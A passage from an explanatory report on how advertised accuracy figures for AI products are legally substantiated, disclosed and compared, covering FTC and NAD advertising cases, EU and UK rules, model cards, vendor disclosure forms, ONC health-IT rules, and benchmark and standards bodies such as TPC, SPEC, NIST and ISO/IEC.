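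Sellers have more freedom with puffery, meaning boasts that ordinary buyers do not take seriously. A single advertisement can contain both puffery and factual claims. In a 1963 case about a swimming aid worn under a bathing suit, the FTC treated "invisible" as harmless exaggeration but found "unsinkable" deceptive. Context can also turn a boast into a factual claim. The FTC refused to excuse "electronic miracle" as puffery in a television antenna advertisement, because the seller's other exaggerated claims would lead buyers to take the phrase more seriously. In *Castrol Inc. v. Pennzoil Company* (1993), another motor-oil case, the Third Circuit rejected a puffery defence because the claim of better engine protection was specific and measurable.

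A percentage is hard to defend as puffery. "Trustworthy AI" might count as puffery on its own, but beside a score of 97, readers could reasonably take it as a claim that someone had measured trustworthiness.

### How the National Advertising Division hears challenges

Legal cases can take more than a decade. The FTC filed its complaint against Sterling in February 1973 and issued its order in July 1983, which took effect in March 1985. The agency's powers are also in dispute. Simpson Thacher's *The Ad Standard* (2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated an FTC order on false advertising issued through the agency's in-house process. The ruling concerned that process, and the FTC can still sue in court.

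The advertising industry has a faster forum, the National Advertising Division (NAD). Anyone may bring a challenge, according to the Advertising Claim Substantiation Handbook's *Dispute Resolution*, though most challengers are competitors. NAD also opens cases itself. After the challenger files a complaint and the advertiser answers with evidence, each side ordinarily has one more chance to respond. NAD decides whether the evidence supports the claim and, if not, recommends that the advertiser change or drop it. Either side may ask to appeal to the National Advertising Review Board. Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026) stresses that the advertiser has to prove its claim, which makes NAD more attractive to a challenger than a Lanham Act suit.

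NAD's rules accommodate companies that want to keep their tests private. Under BBB National Programs' *The Advertising Industry's Process of Voluntary Self-Regulation* (2025), an advertiser may show trade secrets to NAD alone, but must give the challenger a full summary with as much detail as possible about the method and results. Test data must be complete enough for an expert to evaluate. Kelley Drye's *NAD Examines AI Claims* reports that, in a case about an AI baby monitor, NAD seemed troubled that the company had submitted test results without the methodology.

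The process is voluntary, but if an advertiser refuses to take part or to comply, BBB National Programs, the non-profit that runs NAD, refers it to the FTC. NAD's simplest cases take 20 business days. BBB National Programs has charged challengers between $8,400 and $82,950, depending on the type of case and whether the challenger is one of its partners. NAD may decline a case that is too technical for it to analyse meaningfully, and an advertiser can avoid a ruling by permanently withdrawing the claim. Kami Vision withdrew its 99% claim this way, so NAD never analysed it.

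NAD did examine a similar figure in August 2026. SafelyYou had advertised that its AI system detects falls in care homes from video "with over 99% accuracy". According to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain SafelyYou Safety AI Claims Supported* (2026), NAD found that the evidence supported the figure but recommended that the company disclose that it came from a single study. NAD also accepted a claim of only one false alarm per sensor every two years. At that rate, a home with 100 sensors would get about one false alarm a week.

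SafelyYou had less success defending its claim that its system was "proven to reduce falls, risk, and costs while elevating care". Kilpatrick's *AI Claims Under the Microscope* notes that the company had analysed more than 143,000 falls in nearly 500 communities over five years, but that its own report ruled out conclusions about cause. Kelley Drye's *NAD Reminds AI Advertisers* explains that caregivers had used the system's information to change residents' care, and that the studies did not separate the AI's contribution from theirs. NAD recommended changing or dropping the claim. It also treated "industry-leading capabilities and reliability" as a claim of superiority that needed comparative evidence, not as puffery.

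### The rules in the European Union and the United Kingdom

EU law puts less weight on what the company knew before it advertised. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans claims that are likely to deceive average consumers and lead them to make purchases they would not otherwise have made. Courts and authorities can order a company to prove a factual claim, and may treat the claim as inaccurate if the proof is missing or too weak, but the directive does not impose a general duty to hold evidence in advance. It covers only sales to consumers. A 2006 directive protects business buyers from misleading advertising and gives courts the same power to demand evidence.

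The UK also has separate rules for consumers and businesses. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 protects consumers and lets the Competition and Markets Authority fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court first, while regulations from 2008 cover advertising to businesses. The nearest British equivalent of the American doctrine is the advertising industry's own code, which the Advertising Standards Authority applies. The code requires advertisers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before publishing them, including claims made to businesses.

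US law distinguishes less sharply between consumers and business buyers. The FTC has treated small businesses as consumers, competitors can sue over advertisements aimed at companies, and NAD also hears challenges to those advertisements. This matters for AI because most buyers of AI scribes, hiring tools and customer-service agents are organisations.

### Proof of a badly chosen metric

Critics object that a company can prove a number that is not worth knowing. Suppose the company with the X-ray software tests it on 10,000 images, of which 100 show a collapsed lung. The software finds 40 of the 100 and raises 40 false alarms. It judges 9,900 images correctly, so its accuracy is 99%, and the company has solid evidence for the figure. A program that never raised an alarm would also score 99%, because only 1% of the test images show a collapsed lung.

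One reply is the rule on ambiguous claims. Some reasonable buyers would take "99% accurate" to mean that the software finds 99% of collapsed lungs, when it finds 40%. Others would think that 99% of its alarms are right, when half of them are. The company must have evidence for those readings as well as its own, or reword the claim. Quaker State's defeat supports this reply, since its measurements of oil flow did not help it after it advertised protection against wear. NAD took a similar approach to an air purifier whose display read "Clean Air 100%". Mon's *NAD Determines 100% Claims Aren't 100% Clear* recounts that Dyson, a competitor, argued that buyers would think the machine had removed every impurity. NAD told the maker to disclose the basis of the claim clearly, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Recommends Shark NeverChange Air Purifier “Clean Air 100%”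 Claims* (2026).

The reply is weaker when the buyers are specialists. The FTC judges an advertisement by the knowledge of its audience, and a radiologist may know that overall accuracy differs from the share of cases found. A reading that would mislead a patient might therefore not count as reasonable for a radiologist.

A company can also satisfy a proof requirement with careful wording. "Agreed with our reviewers on 99% of the X-rays in our 2026 test" is specific, and the company can prove it. A hospital would still not know how many collapsed lungs the software missed, and could not compare the figure with a competitor's. The law does not always require the company to supply the missing facts, because the FTC does not regard every omission as deceptive, even when the information would help buyers. Home insulation buyers had no standard measure for comparing products, so the FTC required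 sellers to use one test method, relying mainly on its separate power over unfair practices.

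## The case for disclosure of definitions and methods

Some people would close this gap by requiring companies to publish what each number means, what they tested and who scored the results. Companies could still choose their own metrics without prior approval. Buyers would judge the metrics themselves, with enough information to notice when a figure doesn't suit their purpose.

Suppose the vendor of the X-ray software with 99% accuracy published the four counts behind that figure: 40 collapsed lungs found, 60 missed, 40 false alarms, and 9,860 other images correctly cleared. A hospital could see that the software misses 60% of cases. It could also estimate how the software would do on its own patients. Only 1% of the vendor's test images showed a collapsed lung. In a hospital where 5% do, 10,000 images would include 500 collapsed lungs. At the same rates, the software would find 200 of them,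 miss 300, and raise about 38 false alarms. The same software's accuracy would drop to 96.6%.

TORTUS published enough of its counts for readers to convert its hallucination rate from a per-sentence figure to a per-note one, but readers of Pieces Technologies' advertisement had to guess the unit.

### From model cards to evaluation checklists

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed that developers publish a short document, called a model card, with a trained model. The card covers the model's details, intended use, metrics, test data, training data and results, the factors (such as a person's age) that might affect performance, and ethical concerns and caveats. The proposal was partly a response to overall scores that hide poor results for particular groups. One example in the paper is a card for a program that detects smiles in photographs. It breaks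 the errors down by age and gender, and shows that when the program labeled a face as smiling, it was wrong more often for older men than for other groups.

In the same year, Arnold and colleagues at IBM proposed a "FactSheet" for AI services. They modelled it on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a manufacturer states that its product meets a given standard.

More recent proposals focus on the tests themselves. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of whether an AI model could help someone cause harm with chemistry or biology. It covers elicitation (how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance), the scores, and how the developer interpreted them. Developers usually write these reports to tight commercial deadlines, so the standard includes examples showing what is essential. It also takes into account that publishing some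 details could help an attacker.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes questions about whether the company ran the same test on earlier versions without reporting it, and whether the reported score belongs to the version customers receive. It also includes questions about who saw the results before publication and what stopped the company from publishing other evaluations.

Unreported tests matter because some versions of a product will score well by luck. Suppose a company tests ten versions on 100 cases each, and every version is right 90% of the time in the long run. The best of the ten will typically score 94% or 95%. If the company publishes only that score, buyers will get too favourable an impression, even though the company reported the test accurately. Asgari and colleagues avoided this by reporting all 18 of their experiments, including the ones that went badly.

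*Evaluation Cards* also mentions two techniques for companies that need to keep their tests private. A canary is a unique string of characters that the tester puts in the test files. If a model can reproduce the string, the files have probably entered its training data. A cryptographic commitment lets a company prove that it didn't change its test plan after seeing the results. The company first publishes a short code calculated from the plan's text. When it later releases the plan, anyone can recalculate the code and check that it matches.

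### What a complete report contains

Taken together, these proposals and the problems with scribe companies' figures suggest that a complete report on an advertised number would contain the following:

- the definition of a success or an error, with borderline examples and the severity at which an error starts to count
- the unit of count and the raw totals, including all four counts for a detector
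- the number and source of the test cases, how the company chose them, the base rate, and any overlap with the training data
- the graders, their instructions, and how often two of them agreed on the same case
- the version and settings that the company tested, and whether customers get the same ones
- the name and version of each rival, and whether the company tested it under the same conditions
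- the margin of error, and separate results for groups or settings where performance may differ
- other tests of the same quality that the company ran, and its reasons for not publishing them
- who carried out and paid for the test
- the uses for which the company doesn't expect the figure to hold.

Most of these entries need only a line or two, and the company that calculated the figure should already have the information. The graders' instructions are easy to overlook, but in Fox and colleagues' study, changing them alone more than tripled the share of scribe notes marked as having an error.

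A partial report can leave out information a buyer needs, as Abridge's white paper does with its checker's false-alarm rate. Even complete reports wouldn't let a hospital rank two companies if one counted sentences and the other counted claims.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires part of such a report for high-risk AI systems, which include systems for listed uses, such as hiring and creditworthiness checks, and AI in certain regulated products, such as many medical devices. Under Article 15, the provider (usually the company that sells the system under its own name) must declare the system's accuracy levels and the relevant accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to state the accuracy that users can expect and any known circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, the provider must also describe the test data and the system's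 performance for particular groups of people.

The Act largely lets the provider choose the metric. The X-ray company could declare 99% accuracy, although a regulator might object that overall accuracy is not a relevant metric for software that looks for a rare condition. The provider's full test reports belong in its technical documentation, which the authorities can demand but buyers cannot.

None of this applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

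The United States has had a stricter disclosure duty for certified health record software but is about to abolish it. In late 2023 the federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) finalised a rule requiring developers of federally certified electronic health record software to disclose 31 "source attributes" about any predictive tool it included, such as a sepsis alert. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls this the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the attributes included the tool's funding source, intended use, out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of its training and test data. Developers also had to report how they had validated the tool and how well it performed. The California Attorney General (2026) compared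 the attributes to a nutrition label.

The rule, as set out in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), covered only tools that the developer supplied as part of its own software, so a hospital that bought a tool separately could not rely on the rule. For some attributes, including results on data from a different source than the training data, the software only had to indicate when the information was missing. A developer that had never tested its tool on another hospital's patients could therefore comply by marking the entry as unavailable, which would at least tell the hospital that nobody had done the test.

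In October 2026, ONC finalised a rule, HTI-5, that removes the 31 attributes. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that it cuts 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revises seven. ONC had proposed cutting 34, according to its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, so it dropped most of the planned removals but still removed the attributes. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Department of Health and Human Services*, and the old duty stands until then.

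According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a post on a health care and AI blog, ONC reasoned that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and a federal rule against discrimination. The law firm Reed Smith adds that ONC's proposal cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) puts ONC's expected savings at $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule, so it doesn't show what the cards alone cost.

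Most of the public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters argued that the main readers of the cards were the hospital staff who buy software and monitor its safety. This is a good objection, because the committee that chose a sepsis alert has reason to study how the company validated it, even if the doctor who receives the alert does not. ONC's evidence about clinicians is of little use for judging whether the cards helped such committees. A hospital can still write the 31 attributes into its contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, but a small hospital may lack the bargaining power to make a large vendor agree.

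Other American disclosure duties are narrower. Lenders, for instance, must tell rejected applicants the credit score behind the decision, and Texas's settlement with Pieces Technologies requires that company to explain the metrics it advertises.

### What vendors wrote on a government form

The best evidence on how vendors respond to requests for disclosure comes from American state and local governments. The GovAI Coalition, which now has more than 600 public organisations as members, has written an AI FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions for companies that sell to them. The coalition keeps completed forms in a registry that buyers can search. Its reviewers mostly check that a form is complete, not whether the answers are accurate or informative.

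*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined all 39 forms that vendors had submitted by October 2025. The researchers, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They scored the forms with a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit. A score of 1 meant the vendor disclosed little or no relevant information, 2 meant partial disclosure, and 3 meant substantive disclosure. Two researchers scored each form independently and then settled their differences.

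Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 forms scoring 3. On evaluation, 22 scored 1. Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, although 18 of those named or described a metric, such as word error rate. The vendors that did give results often described the test data only as "internal" or "proprietary". None of them had used a public dataset, so a buyer could not rerun a test or try a competitor's product on the same data.

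One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Another claimed "high accuracy" with no basis for comparison. Some answered the question about performance with business results, such as a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". Saving that time is useful to a city with too much paperwork, but the figure doesn't show whether the faster reports were correct. Elsewhere on the forms, vendors promised to "revolutionize government operations" and to help towns "maximize efficiency".

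The answers about training data were equally thin, and 22 forms scored 1. One vendor had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images" but didn't specify what they showed. A more informative answer, which scored 2, was that a chatbot for residents had learned from "publicly available government webpages".

The vendors in this study had all joined a coalition that promotes disclosure, so companies outside it may well disclose less. The sample is small, and the scores depend on judgement because the researchers had to adapt a rubric that was not designed for this form. But the count of forms without any results depends much less on the rubric. The study cannot show whether the vendors that reported no results withheld them or had never measured performance.

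### Why vendors disclose so little

In the interviews, vendors gave several reasons for their vague answers. Many saw the form as advertising, since it might be a customer's first encounter with their product. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Some agency staff also cared more about what a product did than how it worked.

Vendors also worried that disclosure would help their competitors. Anything a company sends to an American public agency may become public under freedom-of-information laws, and one vendor said its answers "could get right into your competitor's hands". Another would not describe its methods because "that's our edge". Small companies without legal departments were especially cautious.

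Other vendors did not have the information. Many build their products on a model from a larger company, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and don't know what data that company trained it on. Several vendors also wrote that performance depends on how the customer uses the product.

These are good reasons for withholding prompts, source code and training data, but they don't explain the missing test results. A company can disclose that two of its employees checked 500 answers without giving a rival anything to copy. A vendor that cannot examine GPT-4's training data can still test its own chatbot on residents' questions. If results depend on how customers use the product, the vendor can report several typical cases. A more likely explanation for many of the gaps is that publishing a mediocre score could lose a sale, while leaving the answer vague had no consequences for the vendor.

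Larger AI companies publish more results but are also weak on disclosing methods. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began at Stanford University, scores developers of large general-purpose models on how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan and Klyman, 2025) found that developers tend to publish evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, but disclose less about their methods, outsiders' involvement, whether others can reproduce the results, and overlap between training and test data. A buyer of a large model is therefore likely to find plenty of scores, but may not be able to tell whether the model was trained on the test data.

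The average score in the index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Its compilers had changed the indicators and the list of companies, so the drop does not mean that each company became less open. The index covered five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and they scored in the middle of the range. Wan and Klyman suggest that major companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little incentive to aim for a high one.

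### Whether a form can start a conversation

Defenders of disclosure can reply that the FactSheet was never meant to decide a purchase by itself. Kuehnert and colleagues largely agree. They advise agencies to treat the form as a starting point for questions, and the coalition not to certify products based on it alone. If a vendor writes that it manages bias through a "mandatory human review process", a city can ask who the reviewers are, what they check and how often they overrule the software. One agency employee recalled a vendor that gave a frank but imperfect answer because it "felt safe in the relationship". Several vendors also thought openness would bring them better opportunities in the long run.

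The interviews support this reply only in part. They show that some buyers and sellers use the form in this way and value it, but the study did not compare agencies that used the form with agencies that did not, or check whether follow-up questions produced better information. Follow-up questions also require expertise, and both vendors and agency staff acknowledged that agencies may be unable to interpret technical answers. What one city learns in a meeting helps other cities only if that city shares it, so Kuehnert and colleagues suggest networks in which governments exchange their experience as customers. For rigorous assessment, they would add independent audits, trial runs and tests of the system.

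Another reply is that disclosure fails when it is voluntary, so governments should make it compulsory. The FactSheet study can't settle this because it examined only voluntary answers. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored above average on the transparency index, which is some encouragement, but companies that were already open may have been more willing to sign. Kuehnert and colleagues warn that compulsory forms with open-ended questions could have many of the same weaknesses, and they call for research on whether the AI Act's requirements encourage or discourage openness.

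The design of the form probably matters as much as whether it is compulsory. A vendor can answer a general question about performance with a slogan, but that is much harder when the form has a box for the number of test cases. ONC's rule had specific entries of this kind and required developers to say when information was missing. A government could also let vendors submit sensitive details confidentially, as the National Advertising Division does with trade secrets, and publish only the definitions, counts and results. That would address the vendors' strongest objection, that competitors would read their forms.

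## The case for common metrics set by standards bodies

Even when two companies disclose everything about their tests, a buyer can't compare their products if the tests measured different things. People who favour common metrics want an organisation that no single seller controls to decide what counts as an error, how to run the test and how to report the result. Every company selling the same kind of product would then publish a figure measured the same way. Computer makers have worked roughly this way since the late 1980s, and the US government tests face recognition software in a similar way. Most standards bodies that work on AI have been more cautious, publishing advice on how to measure but leaving the choice of metric to whoever runs the test.

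### Rival speed claims in the computer industry

In the 1980s, computer makers advertised processors by MIPS (millions of instructions per second) and database systems by transactions per second. MIPS figures were hard to compare because one processor's instruction could do much more work than another's. Transactions had the same problem until 1985, when the computer scientist Jim Gray and two dozen colleagues published a test modelled on bank tellers recording deposits and withdrawals. Many companies then ran the test without the terminals and network that real tellers would use, which made their systems look faster.

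Eight companies founded the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) in 1988 to settle such disputes. One of its best-known benchmarks, TPC-C, imitates a wholesaler's order system and measures how many new orders the system handles per minute. A company that advertises this speed must also give the price per unit of speed and the date customers can buy the system. A council-certified auditor checks the result, the company publishes a full description of the set-up, and competitors have 60 days to challenge it. In 2009 Oracle advertised that it would beat IBM on TPC-C before submitting any result. The council fined Oracle $10,000 and told it to withdraw the advertisement.

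Workstation makers formed the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) in the same year as the TPC. Its processor benchmark is a set of real programs. For each program, SPEC divides the time a reference machine needs by the time the tested machine needs, and the score is the geometric mean of these ratios. A committee of SPEC members reviews results before SPEC publishes them, but SPEC does not require an outside auditor.

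Companies still tried to game both benchmarks. One of the ten programs in SPEC's first set, matrix300, multiplied large grids of numbers, and improved compilers (the software that translates programs into a processor's instructions) could rearrange that work to run several times faster. Making one of the ten programs nine times faster raises the geometric mean by about 25% (9^(1/10) ≈ 1.25), even though the machine is no faster at the other nine. SPEC dropped matrix300 from its next set. In 2024 it invalidated more than 2,600 published results because an Intel compiler had used advance knowledge of one test program.

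Companies still looked for loopholes under these rules, but the loopholes were easier to find because competitors could read exactly how each result was produced. A private benchmark such as CursorBench gives competitors much less information to check.

### Face recognition: sealed data and one protocol

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, runs the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. Developers send NIST a compiled program, and NIST runs it on its own computers with photographs the developers never see, including visa photographs, police mugshots and pictures from border crossings. NIST also limits how often each developer may submit, so a company can't test dozens of versions and advertise the one that scored best by chance.

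To check someone's identity, face recognition software compares two photographs and counts them as a match if their similarity score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the software less likely to accept a stranger (a false match) but more likely to reject the right person (a false non-match). A vendor could therefore make either error rate look excellent by moving the threshold. NIST prevents this by finding, for each program, the threshold that gives a fixed false match rate, such as one in a million, and then comparing the programs' false non-match rates.

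The same procedure would make Abridge's figure for its note checker much more useful. A tester could adjust every company's checker until it wrongly flagged 2% of correct claims, then compare how many unsupported claims each one caught.

NIST ranks the algorithms in public tables and breaks down their errors by group. Its 2019 report covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers, tested on about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. False match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to 100, though the gaps were much smaller for some developers than for others. A police force choosing software can look up these results, and the FTC later used the rankings to check an advertising claim by IntelliVision.

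The tests cover the matching software but not a customer's cameras, lighting or staff, and the program a developer submits may differ from the one it sells. Face recognition is unusually easy to grade because records usually establish whether two photographs show the same person, but no such record exists of what belongs in a clinical note. If NIST ran a similar test of AI scribes, it would first have to standardize the graders' instructions, because Fox and colleagues found that different instructions could change the ranking of products.

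NIST has begun to extend this approach to other AI. In July 2026, it launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, a voluntary programme that tests models on sealed data with common metrics and scoring (NIST, 2026). The first three tasks, drawn from quantum science, genomics and public safety, involve analysing images. None covers the scribes, hiring tools or customer-service agents whose advertised figures buyers now struggle to compare.

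### AILuminate: a shared safety grade for chatbots

MLCommons, a consortium of AI companies, chipmakers and academics, released a benchmark called AILuminate in December 2024 to grade the safety of general-purpose chatbots. It covers 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, self-harm, hate, defamation and unqualified specialist advice. MLCommons published half of the roughly 24,000 prompts for practice and keeps the other half hidden for official tests. AI graders, which vendors also cannot see, check whether each answer breaks the written rules for its category.

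The overall grade depends on how often a chatbot breaks the rules compared with a reference system, which MLCommons built from the results of small, openly available models. The table shows the grades, assuming a reference system that breaks the rules in 2% of its answers.

| Grade | Rule-breaking answers | If the reference rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Fewer than 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate | 0.1% to 1% |
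| Good | Half to 1.5 times the reference rate | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | Above 6% |

In the first round, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models earned Very Good, OpenAI's GPT-4o earned Good, and no system earned Excellent. Excellent also requires very accurate grading, because it allows fewer than 12 violations in 12,000 answers (under 0.1%). If the AI graders wrongly flagged one acceptable answer in 1,000, a chatbot that never broke a rule would probably miss the top grade about half the time.

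A relative grade is easy to read but leaves out the rate of violations. "Good" could mean that a chatbot breaks the rules in 1% of its answers or in 3%. If MLCommons changed the reference system, the same chatbot could also get a different grade.

Vendors may practise on the public prompts, but they can advertise an official grade only after a test on the hidden ones. The grade applies to one version of a system and to single questions in ordinary chat. It is not evidence about long conversations, deliberate attempts to defeat a chatbot's safeguards, or a medical product that uses the same model. MLCommons also requires any company that advertises an unreviewed result from MLPerf, its family of speed benchmarks, to state that the result is unverified.

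### What NIST's guidance fixes

Outside its own test programmes, NIST mostly advises people on how to evaluate AI. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation issued a draft, AI 800-2, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes as preliminary, voluntary practices. They cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running tests, and analysing and reporting results. They are meant for technical staff at companies that build, buy or test AI, though NIST hopes they will also inform procurement.

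The NIST draft's advice on reporting would fix several faults in vendors' figures. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) goes through the draft's numbered practices, which include quantifying uncertainty, considering whether to publish results for individual test items as well as averages, and qualifying claims. But a company can follow all of these practices and still choose its own construct, benchmark and unit of count.

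The Princeton researchers objected that the draft concentrates on accuracy. They ran 14 models more than 500 times and found that reliability had improved only marginally while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability includes the consistency that Sierra's pass^k measures. If an agent always fails the same tasks, its owner can avoid assigning them to it. The researchers recommend running each task several times and reporting the severity of failures. They also argue that 90% accuracy may be adequate when a person checks the work but not when the agent acts alone.

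A second publication, NIST's AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, explains that one accuracy figure can be used to estimate two things. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions.

Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly and would give the same answers every time. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%. Its generalized accuracy is less certain, because the benchmark could have contained a different 200 questions. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200), or about 2.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 74% to 86%. A rival that scored 84% would be better at this test but might not be better at the work the test represents. NIST found pairs of real models that differed significantly in benchmark accuracy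 but not in generalized accuracy.

An average can also hide how consistently a model performs. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, but they answered individual questions about tables more consistently than those about formal logic. NIST measured this with a statistical model that separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST leaves the choice of method to evaluators and says no single formula suits every evaluation.

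NIST's other recent work is equally flexible. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a four-stage method that organisations can use to design their own assessments. NIST's *Metrology Center* lists metrics and tools for organisations to choose from, but NIST doesn't endorse them. In November 2026 the centre now abbreviated CAISSI asked for comments on a further draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much people's performance improves when they have AI to help them.

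### ISO/IEC: formulas, quality terms and management

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write joint standards through committees of national experts. The closest they have come to a common accuracy metric is TS 4213, *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), a technical specification for software that sorts items into classes. It defines accuracy, precision, recall and related measures by formula. The hypothetical X-ray software with 99% accuracy has a recall (the share of collapsed lungs it finds) of 40% and a precision (the share of its alarms that are right) of 50%. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 ÷ (0.4 + 0.5), or about 44%.

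The specification warns that accuracy alone can mislead, and sets rules for fair comparison. Testers must use the same test data for every model and must not train or tune any model on it. They should also check the data for accidental clues. For example, if every cat photograph is sharp and every dog photograph is blurry, software can pass by detecting blur. But the choice of metric depends on the use, so the X-ray company could still advertise accuracy while a competitor advertised recall.

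ISO/IEC 25059, published in 2023, adapts an older model of software quality to AI and adds terms such as robustness, transparency and user controllability. The shared vocabulary helps a hospital write a contract, but the standard does not set a passing score.

Vendors are more likely to advertise ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and processes an organisation uses to manage its AI. Outside auditors can certify a company against it by checking, for example, that the company assesses risks, monitors its systems and acts on problems. They don't measure how often an AI scribe makes errors, so a company whose scribe makes one error per 100 notes and a company whose scribe makes one per note could both pass if each followed an adequate process.

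ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025) makes this limit explicit: the certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The rules do protect the audit's independence, since a certifier may not act as a consultant on AI management to a company it certifies. It must also refuse to audit if it cannot see confidential material it needs. A separate product certification scheme could draw on the management audit, but it would have to examine the product too.

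### European standards for the AI Act

Standards carry more legal weight under the EU's AI Act. If a company follows a harmonised standard, the authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission has requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal. In 2023 the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on subjects including risk management, data quality, accuracy, robustness and quality management. The two organisations missed the original deadline of April 2025 and are still writing the standards.

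A draft standard on quality management, prEN 18286, reached public consultation in October 2025. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it concerns a company's processes. The standards work on accuracy matters more for comparing products, because the Act requires companies to declare accuracy metrics but doesn't specify which ones. That work has to suit systems as different as CV filters and exam-marking software, so it will probably give rules for selecting and reporting metrics instead of requiring the same one for every system.

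The table compares what these documents and programmes settle.

| Document or programme | What it fixes | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST face recognition tests | Metric, test data and reporting | Running |
| NIST AI Technology Evaluation | Metric, test data and scoring for each task | Started July 2026 |
| AILuminate | Metric, prompts, graders and grades | In use since December 2024 |
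| NIST AI 800-2 | Methods of testing and reporting | Draft issued January 2026 |
| NIST AI 800-3 | Statistical methods | Published February 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Formulas and rules for comparison, with a choice of metric | Published 2022 |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Quality vocabulary | Published 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management process | Published 2023 |
| prEN 18286 | Management process | Draft |

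### Whether standards take too long

Defenders of private tests can point out that consensus is slow and AI changes quickly. Gray's test appeared in 1985, but the TPC did not publish its first benchmark until 1989. ISO/IEC published TS 4213 a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT and marked it for revision in October 2025. The specification's formulas for classifiers don't cover the hard part of grading a written note, which is deciding what counts as an error.

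NIST acknowledges the problem and is trying to speed up standards work with "zero drafts", detailed proposals that it writes with public input and gives to standards bodies as a starting point. It announced the project in March 2025 and released its first full draft, on documentation, in July 2026. A planned draft on testing is still an outline, and NIST has decided that the draft won't focus on specific methods.

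The objection applies most strongly to fixed test questions. SPEC kept the processor test programs it introduced in 2006 until 2017, which gave compiler writers years to study them. Definitions, units of count and reporting formats go out of date more slowly. A standard could define a major omission in a clinical note and require companies to report major omissions per note, while a testing body replaced the recorded consultations used for testing every few months. NIST's face recognition programme already accepts new software continually.

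### Whether industry would control the metric

Companies have the most expertise in testing AI and the most to gain from a lenient test. MLCommons, the TPC and SPEC all have sellers among their members. NIST says that its AI 800-2 draft reflects its experience working with leading American AI organisations. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale, which sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, produced DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. Meta, which develops AI models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025.

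Rivalry between vendors gives some protection against biased metrics. IBM had good reason to object when Oracle misused TPC-C, and companies would object to a shared test that favoured a competitor. Rivalry doesn't help when all the vendors want the same thing. A council of AI scribe companies might agree to count hallucinations and leave out omissions, which were nine times as common per note in TORTUS's experiments. Hospitals and patients would need votes on the definition, and an organisation with nothing to sell should hold the hidden test data, as NIST does for face recognition.

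### Whether one metric can suit different uses

A standard metric can also be wrong for a particular buyer. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, gives the example of hiring software. One employer may care most about recall, to avoid missing strong candidates, while another cares more about precision, to avoid interviewing weak ones. The network also warns that automated grading can push testers towards qualities that are easy for a machine to score, rather than the ones they care about, and advises them to check automated scores against human judgements.

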